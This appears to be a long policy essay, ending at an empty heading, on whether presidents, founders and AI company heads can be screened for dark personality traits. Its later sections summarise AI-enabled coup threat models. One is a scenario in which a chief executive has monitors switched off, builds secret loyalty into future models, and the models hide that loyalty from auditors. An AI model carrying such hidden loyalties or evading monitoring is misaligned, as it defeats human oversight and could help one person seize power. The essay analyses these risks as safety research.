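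Richard Nixon was drinking heavily as the Watergate scandal worsened, and his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly sent word that anyone who received unusual orders from the president should check with Schlesinger first. The arrangement depended on Schlesinger's nerve and on commanders' willingness to follow it, and Nixon could have ended it by dismissing him.

Hering asked about sanity, which is narrower than character. A doctor might notice that a president was delusional or drunk, but a callous or sadistic president can be sane and pass any ordinary medical examination. Even a good answer to Hering's question would therefore leave out most of what a personality screen is meant to detect.

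### Who vets the president's staff

The president's own office decides which White House staff pass vetting, which may limit how much vetting them can make up for the lack of vetting of the president. The FBI investigates new staff, and the Personnel Security Office, part of the Executive Office of the President, grants or refuses the clearance. Military personnel and defence contractors who support the president go through a further suitability check, according to ClearanceJobs. This check covers even Boeing employees in Texas who work on the presidential aircraft and will probably never come near the president, but the White House's own staff are exempt.

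Officials can also overrule the clearance staff. In 2019 Tricia Newbold, who worked in the Personnel Security Office, told congressional investigators that officials in Trump's first administration had reversed at least 25 refusals. She said the reasons for refusal included foreign influence, conflicts of interest, drug use and criminal conduct. This is one employee's account, written up by the staff of a committee with a Democratic majority, and it doesn't name the people who got clearances. A reversal isn't necessarily an abuse, since a cautious reviewer can be wrong and the rules leave room for judgement. Newbold's more damaging complaint was that the officials often failed to record why they disagreed or what risks they were accepting, which makes their decisions hard to check later.

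On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump bypassed the reviewers. His *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (2025) gave immediate top-secret clearances, valid for up to six months, to everyone his White House Counsel listed. The counsel could add names or revoke a clearance. Trump blamed a backlog left by the previous administration. Perez, Cohen and Lillis reported for CNN that Trump had helped cause the backlog, and that national security lawyers called the move unusual, if not unprecedented.

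The 1995 order already provided a legal route to quick clearances. It lets security staff grant temporary access during an investigation if the person meets minimum standards and there is a written justification. The memorandum instead gave the choice to the president's lawyer. Orpett (2025) observes in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* that it granted access without waiting for full investigations. Outsiders could hardly check the result. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee told NOTUS that they had not seen the list, according to *Trump's Rush List for Security Clearances Poses Risks*.

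A president can weaken vetting elsewhere in the government by choosing who runs an agency. ProPublica's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025) reports that Patel, a Trump appointee, excused his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior staff from having to pass the bureau's polygraph. The deputy director runs the FBI day to day and sees some of the government's most secret intelligence. The reporters relied on unnamed officials and could not establish whether Bongino had taken the test. The FBI denied that any of the three had failed and called the article "riddled with falsehoods", but did not say which parts were false. One former official knew of only one waiver in seven years under the previous director, Christopher Wray, and it was for an outside expert whose results were inconclusive.

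Polygraphs are a doubtful measure of anything, so the loss of accuracy may be small, but the loss of independence matters more. Former employees told ProPublica that the FBI had also used the polygraph to ask senior staff whether they had said anything negative about Patel. If so, a leader who could not be made to take the test was using it to look for disloyalty.

Most of these examples come from Trump's two terms, but other presidents have the same powers, and waivers are a normal part of the system. Agency heads can allow temporary access before an investigation is complete, and the heads of Pentagon departments can admit people despite problems that would usually rule them out. Distrust of presidential appointees is also old. In the late 1940s, American codebreakers were reading Soviet messages in a project called Venona. Senior officers worried about security among Harry Truman's staff,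 so they withheld the project's reports from the White House or disguised where the information came from. Historians still disagree about whether Truman himself knew. The officers may well have protected an important secret, but they did it by withholding some information from an elected government, and voters could not hold them to account.

### Removing a leader who is already in office

Impeachment is one of two ways the Constitution provides to remove a president before the term ends. The House brings charges of "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", and the Senate can convict by a two-thirds vote. The Senate can then permanently bar the person from future office, as a personality screen might, but only because of something the president has done. Senators may take a cruel or deceitful character as a reason to believe the charges, but they can't convict on character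 alone.

The 25th Amendment deals with incapacity. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to do the job, and the vice president takes over. If the president disputes this, two thirds of both houses must side with the vice president. Congress may substitute another body for the cabinet, and in 2020 Representative Jamie Raskin proposed a commission of doctors and former senior officials, though the vice president would still have had to agree. But a president high in Machiavellianism is usually able to do the job, and may be very good at parts of it. Presidents with the traits that worry Althaus and Baumann generally already had them when they won the election.

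Parliamentary systems give a leader's colleagues more power. A prime minister normally needs the support of a majority in parliament to stay in office, and the governing party can often withdraw that support within days. Australian parties replaced four serving prime ministers between 2010 and 2018. In Britain, Boris Johnson announced his resignation in July 2022 after dozens of ministers and aides quit in about two days. Such a party could ask all its leadership candidates to take an assessment without amending a constitution.

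Such parties tend to lack a motive to vet their leaders. Colleagues usually turn on a leader when they expect to lose their seats or when a scandal becomes unbearable, and they will put up with a good deal from a winner. The Conservatives chose Boris Johnson in 2019 knowing that The Times had sacked him as a young reporter for inventing a quotation. Their MPs had known him for years, so they could have learned little about his honesty from a questionnaire.

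A one-party state may examine its officials far more closely than any democracy does. The Chinese Communist Party keeps files on officials and interviews their colleagues before promoting them. A future leader goes through decades of this, and for most of that time has superiors who could block a promotion. The leader, however, is in charge of the examiners. Before the 2022 party congress, Xi Jinping headed the group that examined candidates for the next Central Committee, the body that formally elects the party's leader. This put him in much the same position as a controlling owner who picks the directors.

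Lenin judged Stalin's character rightly, in writing and early enough to matter. In January 1923, seriously ill, he dictated a note that called Stalin too rude and suggested removing him as the Communist Party's general secretary, a post that gave Stalin great influence over party appointments. The party's leaders discussed the note after Lenin died the following year and kept Stalin on. Some of them thought they needed him against Trotsky.

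### Voters as the gatekeeper

A principled reason for leaving elected leaders out of any screening system is that voters already decide. The justices in *Powell* and *Thornton* relied on it when they wrote that "the people should choose whom they please to govern them". The winner of an American presidential election may have more than 70 million votes. If a panel of psychologists could keep that person out of office, a few unelected people could overrule all those voters.

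Voters also have to compare candidates with each other, whereas a panel decides whether a single candidate is acceptable. Voters might reasonably prefer a vain candidate with sensible policies to a modest one who would start a war, and a test of vanity would rule out the wrong person.

A sitting president or a friendly legislature that appointed the panel could fill it with allies and use it to disqualify rivals, which would be worse than having no screen. Althaus and Baumann warn of governments that brand their opponents as psychopaths, and the reports of loyalty questions at the FBI suggest how this might begin. The age and citizenship rules in the Constitution are harder to abuse because almost anyone can check them, whereas a screen for dark traits would require somebody to choose a cut-off.

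The US Constitution already restricts whom voters may choose as president. They can't elect a 34-year-old, a naturalised citizen or someone who has already won the presidency twice. Few people think these limits make the country undemocratic. So the objection to vetting can't apply to every restriction on voters' choice. It is strongest when officials would apply a vague standard, and much weaker when vetting would only give voters better information, since they would still make the decision. A candidate who is good at deception may hide from them most of what an investigator could find in old records or hear from former colleagues.

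The democratic defence also relies on voters being able to replace a bad president after four years. That is less reassuring if the president can do irreversible damage in the meantime. Nuclear weapons have made this possible for decades, and powerful AI may do so too. A president in a second term also doesn't have to worry about re-election.

An expert veto over elected leaders seems a bad idea, at least until someone can explain how to stop the leaders it is meant to restrain from controlling it. But no electorate chose founders and controlling owners such as Musk and Zuckerberg, so a law that made them pass an assessment before they could control a leading AI company would not overrule any voters.

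## How much risk remains when only subordinates are screened

If founders, controlling owners and heads of state stay exempt while everyone below them has to pass a screen, the remaining risk depends on how often people with extreme dark traits reach the top and how much help they need from others once there. Much research addresses the first question, but most of it is weak. Answering the second requires some arithmetic and a forecast about AI.

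### Who wants to run for office

Researchers have repeatedly asked members of the public whether they have thought of running for office, and compared the answers with scores on dark traits. They usually find a link but disagree about which trait is responsible. Blais, Pruysers and Chen (2019), in *Why Do They Run?*, name narcissism, extraversion and honesty-humility as predictors of ambition, but not Machiavellianism. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that respondents who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more ambitious and more likely to enjoy the work of campaigning.

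The clearest effect size comes from a later survey by Peterson and Palmer, *The Dark is Rising* (2021). They paid 804 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to answer twelve questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After adjusting for age, sex, education, income and a few other factors, they estimated that people at the very top of the combined scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than people at the very bottom to have thought many times about running for office, and about 40 points more likely to feel qualified to run. A matching scale of kindly traits, such as faith in humanity, made no detectable difference to whether people had thought many times about running, and a difference of about 10 points to whether they felt qualified.

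The sixty-point effect is probably too big to take at face value. It compares two extremes, and most people are somewhere in between. The three traits also correlated with each other at 0.81 to 0.89, so the survey could hardly distinguish narcissism from psychopathy. One possible explanation is that some paid respondents agreed with whatever they read. They would score high on every dark trait and also say they had thought about running. Careless answers might also explain why the more Machiavellian respondents reported more charitable activity, although manipulative people may well do charity work for show.

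Thinking about running for office takes no commitment, so it matters more who actually runs. *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (2023) reports on a large, nationally representative American survey in which people who had run for office were more narcissistic than others. The survey measured narcissism with a single question, which asked people whether they were narcissists. Some narcissists are evidently willing to say yes, but a Machiavellian asked the equivalent question would have good reason to say no, and a self-report can't reveal how many did.

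Dark traits may both help and hurt a candidate's chances of winning. Candidates whom experts rate as more psychopathic seem to do somewhat better in national elections, perhaps because voters see boldness as strength. But in an experiment in *The dark side of the mood* (Nai et al., 2023), people liked a candidate less after reading a negative description of the candidate's personality. The two findings are compatible because real candidates don't give voters an honest description of their own personalities.

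### Who wants to found a company

The research on founders has similar weaknesses. *Effect of Narcissism, Psychopathy, and Machiavellianism on Entrepreneurial Intention* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 334 business students at Tianjin University in China. Students with higher combined scores on the three traits were keener to start a business, partly because they were more confident they would be good at it.

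Other studies disagree about the separate traits. In Vietnam, *Selfish personalities influencing start-up intention and motivation* links narcissism and Machiavellianism, but not psychopathy, to the wish to found a company. Two earlier studies it cites found an effect only for narcissism. *Entrepreneurial Intentions of Teams* links two parts of Machiavellianism, willingness to manipulate people and desire for status, to a stronger wish among teams to found a company, and a third, desire for control, to a weaker one.

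Narcissism keeps turning up and has attracted the most attention. *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found 33 articles on it. It may also be the least alarming of the dark traits in a founder. In the Vietnamese study, narcissists leaned towards ventures that help society, presumably in part because such ventures win admiration, whereas Machiavellian respondents leaned towards selfish ones. The three-trait scales in this research leave out sadism, a serious gap if the worry is what a leader might do with unlimited power.

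Wanting to start a business is also very different from controlling a leading AI company. Many students want to be founders, but very few ever employ a thousand people, and the traits that lead someone to start a company may not be the ones that help it become a leader in its field. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* offers a hint about the later stages. It describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which people higher in psychopathy had held more leadership positions, but their peers did not rate them higher as informal leaders. That would fit people who are good at getting appointed but whom colleagues don't follow by choice.

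### What army psychologists wrote down

Better evidence on real politicians comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take two days of military conscription tests, usually at eighteen. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the test records of men born between 1951 and 1980 to lists of everyone who stood for local or national office between 1982 and 2010.

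Men who did reasonably well on the intelligence test went on to an interview with a trained psychologist. The psychologist had already seen their school grades, their physical results and their answers to 70 or 80 questions about friends, family and hobbies. The interview produced a score from 1 to 9 for leadership, based on social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability.

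Politicians scored better than other men, and the gap grew with rank. On leadership, losing candidates were slightly above average, councillors were further above it, and mayors were 0.70 standard deviations above it, or more than a full point on the nine-point scale. On the intelligence test, mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.84. Mayors had the same scores on both tests as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees. Family background explains little of this, because elected politicians outscored their own siblings on leadership by 78% as much as they outscored the population.

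These records have large advantages over an online survey. A professional assessed the conscripts years before any of them held office, and they had no idea the assessment would ever be relevant to politics. But they had a reason to impress the psychologist, since good results led to better military placements.

But the leadership score doesn't measure dark traits. Averages are also a poor guide to extremes, which a screen is meant to catch. Politicians could be more mature than other people on average and still include more of the worst cases.

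Finnish records provide more direct evidence. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues) uses conscripts' tests of seven personality traits, including dutifulness, or how closely a person follows social norms. Men who stood in local elections scored higher than the population on all seven traits, and those who won scored higher still. Dutifulness was one of the better predictors of both standing and winning. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that politics mainly rewards the ruthless.

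The American surveys and the Nordic records could both be right, because the surveys mostly measured a wish to run, whereas the Nordic politicians had already been chosen for a party's list. Dal Bó and colleagues found signs that Swedish parties promote the more able people. If parties also reject some of the worst candidates, the Nordic results are partly evidence that gatekeepers work, and they offer little reassurance about founders, who don't face a gatekeeper. Local councillors are also a poor guide to presidents, and there are too few presidents to study statistically in the same way.

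People who want power are probably somewhat more narcissistic than those who don't, and how many dangerous people reach the top probably depends a lot on who filters them along the way. None of these studies estimates how many founders or heads of state are dangerous.

### Three deputies and an imperfect screen

Invented numbers can still show how much screening subordinates would achieve. Suppose 5% of people are dangerous, meaning that they would do something terrible with great power if they had the chance. Suppose also that the screen flags 60% of dangerous people (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of everyone else (its specificity). A real test for dark traits might do much worse.

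Of 10,000 candidates, 500 are dangerous. The screen rejects 300 of them and passes the other 200. It also passes 9,025 of the 9,500 harmless candidates and rejects the other 475. So 200 of the 9,225 people who pass are dangerous, which means screening reduces the share of dangerous people from 5% to 2.2%.

Now put an exempt leader above three deputies. The chance that the leader is dangerous is 5%. Suppose that a dangerous leader can do great harm only with at least one willing deputy, and that only dangerous deputies are willing. Without a screen, the chance of finding at least one among three is

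1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

and the joint risk, that the leader is dangerous and also finds an accomplice, is 5% of that, or about 0.71%. If the deputies have all passed the screen, the chance of finding an accomplice is

1 − 0.9783³ = 6.4%

and the joint risk is about 0.32%. So a mediocre screen removes more than half of the risk without anyone examining the leader. This is a real point in favour of screening subordinates. It is also easy to lose. If self-selection made leaders twice as likely as other people to be dangerous, the joint risk with screened deputies would be 0.64%, nearly back where it started.

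Screening helps more when the leader needs more people. Some plans fail if even one deputy talks, so a dangerous leader would need all three to be willing. That risk is already only one in 160,000 without screening, and screening the deputies cuts it to about one in two million.

If the leader can act alone, the risk stays at 5% even when a perfect test catches every dangerous deputy. If someone could give the leader the mediocre test, the risk would fall to 2.2%.

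### Deputies the leader has picked

Leaders usually choose their own deputies, but the calculation treats deputies as a random draw from the population. A dangerous leader may look for people with the same outlook, or may drive decent people away. Suppose 30% of such a leader's candidates are dangerous. Without a screen, the joint risk rises to 3.3%. With the screen, 15% of those who pass are still dangerous, and the joint risk is 2.0%. That is almost three times the risk with randomly chosen deputies and no screen.

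A leader can get past the screen by nominating one dangerous person after another. If each has a 40% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in five attempts is 92%. The joint risk is then 4.6%, so the screen is barely an obstacle. A limit on repeat nominations would help, provided somebody other than the leader enforces it. A leader who can waive the screen, as American presidents can with security clearances, doesn't need repeated attempts.

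Harmless people may also help a dangerous leader, out of fear or loyalty or because they don't know what they are helping with. Suppose again that deputies are drawn at random, but that one in ten of the harmless ones would go along with such a leader. The risk is then 1.9% without a screen and 1.6% with one. The screen removes only about 15% of the risk because most of the accomplices lack the traits it detects.

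| What a dangerous leader needs | Risk, deputies unscreened | Risk, deputies screened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three deputies | 0.0006% | 0.00005% |
| At least one deputy | 0.71% | 0.32% |
| At least one, and a tenth of harmless deputies would also help | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| At least one, and the leader picks from a group where 30% are dangerous | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Nobody | 5% | 5% |

The risk depends far more on how much help the leader needs than on whether the deputies are screened. Without screening, the risk is 8,000 times higher if the leader needs none of the three deputies than if the leader needs all of them.

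### When AI can do the subordinates' work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect advanced AI to push leaders towards the bottom row of that table, as they argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

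Machines that could do all these jobs and obeyed one person would remove this protection. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force for the same reason. A new ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped with the coup. The army would not have to be fully automated first, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

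A president might openly demand loyalty from military robots, insisting as commander-in-chief that they obey presidential orders. In one of Forethought's illustrations, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots that developers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.

The head of an AI company could order systems that already obey the company's leadership to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the government and the army might deploy them without knowing about the loyalty. Even without such wide deployment, a leader with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy might be able to use it to seize systems that other people control.

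All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. In April 2025, the three described such abilities as far beyond existing systems, and the gap has since narrowed. They also concede that AI systems won't be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them obey the law, especially in the army. But they doubt that this pressure will always be enough, particularly in a crisis.

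AI could in principle weaken a leader who is exempt from screening. If developers successfully trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, the leader would have subordinates that are harder to bribe or frighten than people. But if one copy of the model complies with an order, the others probably will too, so a million copies give a plot closer to one chance to fail than the three fairly independent chances that three human deputies would give it. Much therefore depends on who controls the training, and in an AI company that may be the leader whom nobody can screen.

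### A chief executive who needs almost nobody

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a detailed scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows the chief executive of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In July 2027 the company has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers better than any human, and he fears that the government will soon push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, so he can plan without asking any engineer for help.

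The AI tells him that it could make the company's future models secretly loyal to him if someone switched off certain monitors and opened certain databases. He already has many of the permissions this requires. To get the others, he tells a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams that he is investigating spies. They grant him the access, and copies of the AI carry out the remaining work.

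By the time the government sets up an oversight committee, the next model already serves the chief executive. Rival companies then insist on auditing the model, but it hides its loyalty from their weaker tools. The government effectively shuts the rivals down and gives their computing power to OpenBrain. By the end of 2028 a friend of the chief executive has won the presidency, and the chief executive goes on to rule through the new president.

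The group's members put the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. These are guesses by people who study such scenarios, without a model or a track record to support them. They assume that humanity avoids a takeover by AI, so someone who thought such a takeover 30% likely would have to lower them to between 1.4% and 14%. The estimates cover only a single person, and AI Futures Project thinks they would be higher if they included small groups.

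The guesses cover any route by which a chief executive might succeed. This particular story is less likely, because it needs many more things to go right for him. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to instil a goal reliably without some way of checking it. Many safety researchers doubt the first assumption. If aligning AI required a slowdown under government supervision, that supervision would also make a secret plot harder.

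The story also depends on one company having a commanding lead. If several companies were close together, as in late 2026, a rival's AI might be able to detect the hidden loyalty, and no government would have to depend on one supplier. The commanding lead seems the most doubtful of the assumptions at present, though one could open quickly if AI began to speed up its own development.

The plot is also risky for the chief executive, because he can't tell an AI that is loyal to him from one that is using him and will discard him later. He would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. The risk might deter a careful person, but it might not deter a narcissist.

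AI Futures Project also thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent it, and more easily than it could prevent AI from going wrong by itself. The chief executive succeeds largely because his company's internal security is poor and few humans are watching. Outsiders could insist on fixing these ordinary failings without judging his personality.

The last assumption is that the chief executive wants power and takes it when the opportunity comes. AI Futures Project leaves readers to judge how likely that is, and there is too little research on founders to settle it. If one company leads, and one chief executive in twenty would seize power given the chance, the probability that its chief executive becomes dictator can't be more than 5%. The upper guess of 20% therefore implies either that people who run AI companies are much more dangerous than that, or that the opportunity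 would tempt many people who had seemed harmless.

Temptation seems to be the better explanation in the story. Its chief executive founded the company hoping to cure cancer and fix the climate. He also likes being in control, but he becomes a megalomaniac only after he gains power. A personality screen might well have passed him ten years earlier. It would probably also have passed the employees who opened the databases, because their weakness was obedience, which is not a dark trait.

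OpenAI's founders worried about much the same thing when they were deciding how to organise the company. In an email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship built on AI. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you ..." when they could create a different one.

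## What screening can do around an exempt leader

Sutskever's advice suits founders who have not yet decided who will control their company, but it comes too late once a leader is exempt. Other people can still screen those around the leader and possible successors, and they can judge the leader from public words and conduct. They might also have screened the leader years earlier, before the exemption began.

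### People whose consent the leader needs

Deputies, directors, trustees and military officers can all be refused their posts. Screening them could work much as it does for missile officers, with records, interviews and repeat checks, plus some measure of dark traits. In an AI company, some of the most important people to screen are fairly junior, such as engineers who can switch off monitoring or give someone private access to an unreleased model.

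Such a screen reduces the number of potential accomplices. Even a mediocre one more than halved the risk in the earlier example, but that example assumed deputies were chosen at random. In practice leaders choose them, and narcissistic leaders seem to choose people like themselves. Junge et al. (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, estimated executives' narcissism from their LinkedIn profiles and found that more narcissistic chief executives appointed more narcissistic people to top management. Fortune (2024) reports that these appointments led to more turnover in top management.

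A LinkedIn profile is a crude measure, since people write one to promote themselves. But the turnover matters because every departure gives the leader another appointment to make and a gatekeeper another chance to refuse one. The outcome depends on who has the final say over appointments. Musk has it at SpaceX, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could assess the directors it elects.

A screen for dark traits would still pass the obedient employees of the OpenBrain story. For posts like theirs, it would make sense to look for people who have refused an improper instruction before and accepted the consequences. Harold Hering would have done well on that test, and the Air Force discharged him. Institutions often find such people a nuisance, and a leader who influences the screen could use it to keep them out.

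Screening the people around an exempt leader depends on people still holding those posts. If a company replaces them with AI, there is nobody left to screen. Forethought recommends that employees keep some influence over AI development even after a company could replace them.

### Successors

A successor can be screened before taking over, while still dependent on other people. When Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned in 1973, Richard Nixon nominated Gerald Ford to replace him, and the 25th Amendment required both houses of Congress to confirm the choice. FBI agents interviewed more than a thousand people about Ford. Congressional committees examined his finances and looked into a lobbyist's claim that he had been a psychotherapist's patient, which Ford denied. Eight months after Ford became vice president, Nixon resigned and Ford succeeded him.

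The United States has thoroughly vetted at least one president before he took office, without amending the Constitution. The investigators looked mainly for corruption, though a committee with the same power could have asked about dark traits. But Congress has this power only when the vice presidency falls vacant. In an ordinary election year, the presidential candidate chooses a running mate, and the campaign decides what private checks to make first.

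Companies have more freedom, and a founder could write into the charter that heirs must pass an independent panel's assessment to inherit the extra votes. Founders might accept this more readily than a test of themselves, because it protects what they have built and implies nothing about their own character. Ten-vote shares also commonly become ordinary shares when sold, so founder control often loosens at the end of a founder's career, although many charters let family trusts keep the votes.

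The weak point of screening successors is the incumbent, who usually has a large say in who comes next and may see an independent-minded successor as a threat. Candidates may also change if they wait a long time between the assessment and the job. Screening successors is useful only if there is a succession, and Forethought warns that someone who seized power with advanced AI might keep it indefinitely, using AI systems to preserve their rule and pursue their goals.

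### Before the exemption begins

Founders and politicians usually become exempt gradually. A founder looking for a first investor has to answer questions, and so does an unknown candidate who wants a party's nomination. Either could face a full assessment at that stage, including calls to former colleagues they didn't offer as references.

An investor could grant a founder shares with ten votes each, on condition that they become ordinary shares if the founder declines a later assessment. The investor could then repeat the screening and would keep some leverage after the founder no longer needs the money.

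Errors are a serious problem this early. In the earlier example, 475 of the 775 people who fail the screen are harmless. If only 1% of candidates were dangerous instead of 5%, nearly nine in ten of those who failed would be harmless. Hardly any of the people who fail would ever have run a leading AI company. Venture investors make most of their money from a few exceptional companies, so even if they were willing to screen, they would be reluctant to turn away good founders on such weak evidence. Losing the extra votes is a milder penalty than losing the investment, so it suits a weak test better.

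Parties may have an electoral reason not to screen candidates too closely. *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?* (Joly and Hofmans, 2023) describes earlier research in which less agreeable Belgian politicians did better in elections, stayed in parliament longer and were more likely to reach elite positions. Most disagreeable people are not dangerous, but a party that rejected the most ruthless of them might still lose seats to one that accepted them.

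Some people also never need a gatekeeper's approval. Musk put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX in its early years. Silvio Berlusconi became Italy's prime minister in 1994, within months of founding a party, and Emmanuel Macron won the French presidency in 2017, about a year after founding his.

### Judging a leader from a distance

Researchers can assess a leader without the leader's consent by studying the leader's speeches, writing or answers to questions, or by asking observers to fill in a questionnaire, and then publish the results. The assessment can't exclude anyone, but it could help backers and voters decide whether to withdraw their support, which is the route Althaus and Baumann describe. It might also motivate a board to examine its chief executive, if the board has the power to do so. However, the American Psychiatric Association has considered it unethical since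 1973 for psychiatrists to offer a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined.

The older method is to ask experts. In 2018 Joly and Hofmans asked eleven Belgian journalists and academics who specialised in American politics to rate Donald Trump's personality on sixty items, and seven did. Researchers usually want agreement between raters of at least 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before drawing even tentative conclusions. The experts' agreement was 0.31 on conscientiousness and about 0.5 on openness, extraversion and neuroticism, but 0.71 on agreeableness and 0.82 on the part of agreeableness that concerns antagonism.

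That last figure is encouraging, because antagonism is the part of ordinary personality closest to the dark traits. But experts can agree and all be wrong, especially when they have watched the same broadcasts. Trump is also unusually easy to observe because he often goes off script, so seven people's ratings of him are a poor guide to how well experts could judge someone more guarded.

Ordinary voters mostly see bad character in the other side's candidate. In *Voters’ Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, Jose, Roseman and colleagues (2025) had 313 people who had voted in 2016 rate both candidates on 17 psychopathic traits, adapted from a checklist that professionals normally complete using a detailed file on the person. On a scale from 1 to 5, Clinton voters gave Trump an average of 4.2 and Clinton 2.1, while Trump voters gave Clinton 3.4 and Trump 2.8.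 With both groups combined, the two candidates' ratings were about equal. A different sample of 300 voters showed much the same pattern in 2020.

Much of the research on chief executives relies on indirect evidence, such as the size of their signatures or the space they take up in the annual report. *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from Prague University of Economics and Business, discusses a meta-analysis of 124 studies that could not establish whether narcissistic leaders help or harm their companies. The psychologist Pavlína Honsová, one of the three researchers behind the meta-analysis, suspects that a basic reason is the lack of an accessible and reliable way to measure narcissism in top managers.

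### What language models add

Software can read far more of a leader's words than a panel of experts can. *Measuring CEO Meanness Using NLP* (Smulowitz, 2026), a research presentation on psychopathy in chief executives, comes closest to a test for dark traits. Smulowitz and two colleagues started with 210 chief executives already scored by direct assessment. They split the executives' answers on calls with financial analysts into about 91,000 passages of 300 words, converted the words into numbers and trained a program to predict the scores. Each executive's average prediction correlated with the assessed score at 0.82 for meanness, which covers callousness and cruelty, and at 0.84 for psychopathy overall.

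Those correlations are remarkably high, but the training and test passages came from the same 210 people. A chief executive who talks about drilling or mortgages every quarter is easy to recognise, so the program could predict well by in effect identifying the speaker and repeating that person's score. A fairer test would train the program on some executives and test it on others. Without that, the results are little help in judging a founder whom nobody has assessed.

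In *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) used language models to classify sentences by 46 leading German politicians for signs of agency (the drive to get ahead) and communion (the drive to get along with others). Compared with human coders, the best model scored 0.77 on a measure that combines the share of signs it found with the share of its finds that were correct. The human coders found a strong sign of either trait in only about 6% of sentences.

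However, both the human coders and the model rated the politicians' public image. Birkenmaier and Lechner point out that what politicians say reflects both their character and how they want to appear, and nobody can determine how much is due to each. They also didn't test dark traits. A Machiavellian politician who spoke warmly about struggling families would presumably score high on communion, and that score would be correct by the method's standards.

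Tests on ordinary people get closer to measuring character, but their results are mixed. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 adults, including firefighters and people with multiple sclerosis, who had also completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. Asking GPT-5 mini to score the transcripts gave weak and inconsistent results. Another model, further trained on transcripts with known scores, reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness in its better run. Its results for extraversion varied more between runs.

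Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used seven commercial AI models, with no extra training, to score personality from people's spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched the people's own questionnaires about as well as ratings by others who know a person usually do, and the average across models matched best. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports similar results for mental health problems, with an average correlation of 0.42.

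Differences in the material may explain much of the disagreement. A diary about whatever is on someone's mind may reveal more than three-minute answers to set questions about stressful events. If so, leaders are harder to assess, because they publish speeches and interviews but keep their stray thoughts private. Aides or a language model may also have written much of what they publish. Smulowitz uses answers to analysts' questions because they are hard to script, but a founder who knew about the scoring could take fewer questions.

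All three studies used ordinary people's descriptions of themselves as the correct answers. That is reasonable for volunteers with little to gain from lying, but a manipulative leader's self-description is the least trustworthy source available. A program that perfectly predicted the leader's questionnaire answers would also reproduce the lies in them.

Fame is a further complication, because a language model that recognises the speaker may base its score on the leader's reputation. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's assessments of public figures' personalities* describes research by Xubo Cao and Michal Kosinski in which ratings of public figures by GPT-3, an early language model, tended to agree with those of human raters. The model had presumably absorbed what people write about those figures.

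### Whether anyone would act on a published assessment

Voters care about character when they believe what they hear about it. *What personality traits do citizens want politicians to have?* (Bergeron et al., 2025) reports a survey and two experiments with nearly 10,000 participants in Belgium, Canada and Israel. A politician's personality affected participants' choices more than gender, age or political experience did, and participants valued conscientiousness more than extraversion. Nai et al. found that dark traits lower people's opinion of a candidate more than pleasant traits raise it. Some voters react differently, as the title of Nai's *Populist voters like dark politicians* suggests.

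Experiments like these usually tell participants what a candidate is like, and participants have little reason to doubt the description. A real assessment would come from a named psychologist or from software, and the candidate would call it a smear. Given how Trump and Clinton voters rated the two candidates, many supporters would probably agree with their candidate. A published assessment might work better in a primary, where voters choose among candidates from their own party and have less reason to defend any one of them.

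The evidence on investors is thinner. Smulowitz found that when meaner chief executives announced acquisitions, their companies' shares did worse over the next day or two, relative to expected returns, than those of other acquirers. Those investors had no meanness scores, so they may just have been reacting to worse deals. An investor with a reliable narcissism score would still not know whether to buy or sell, because the 124 studies don't settle whether narcissism is good for a company.

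### Limits that don't depend on character

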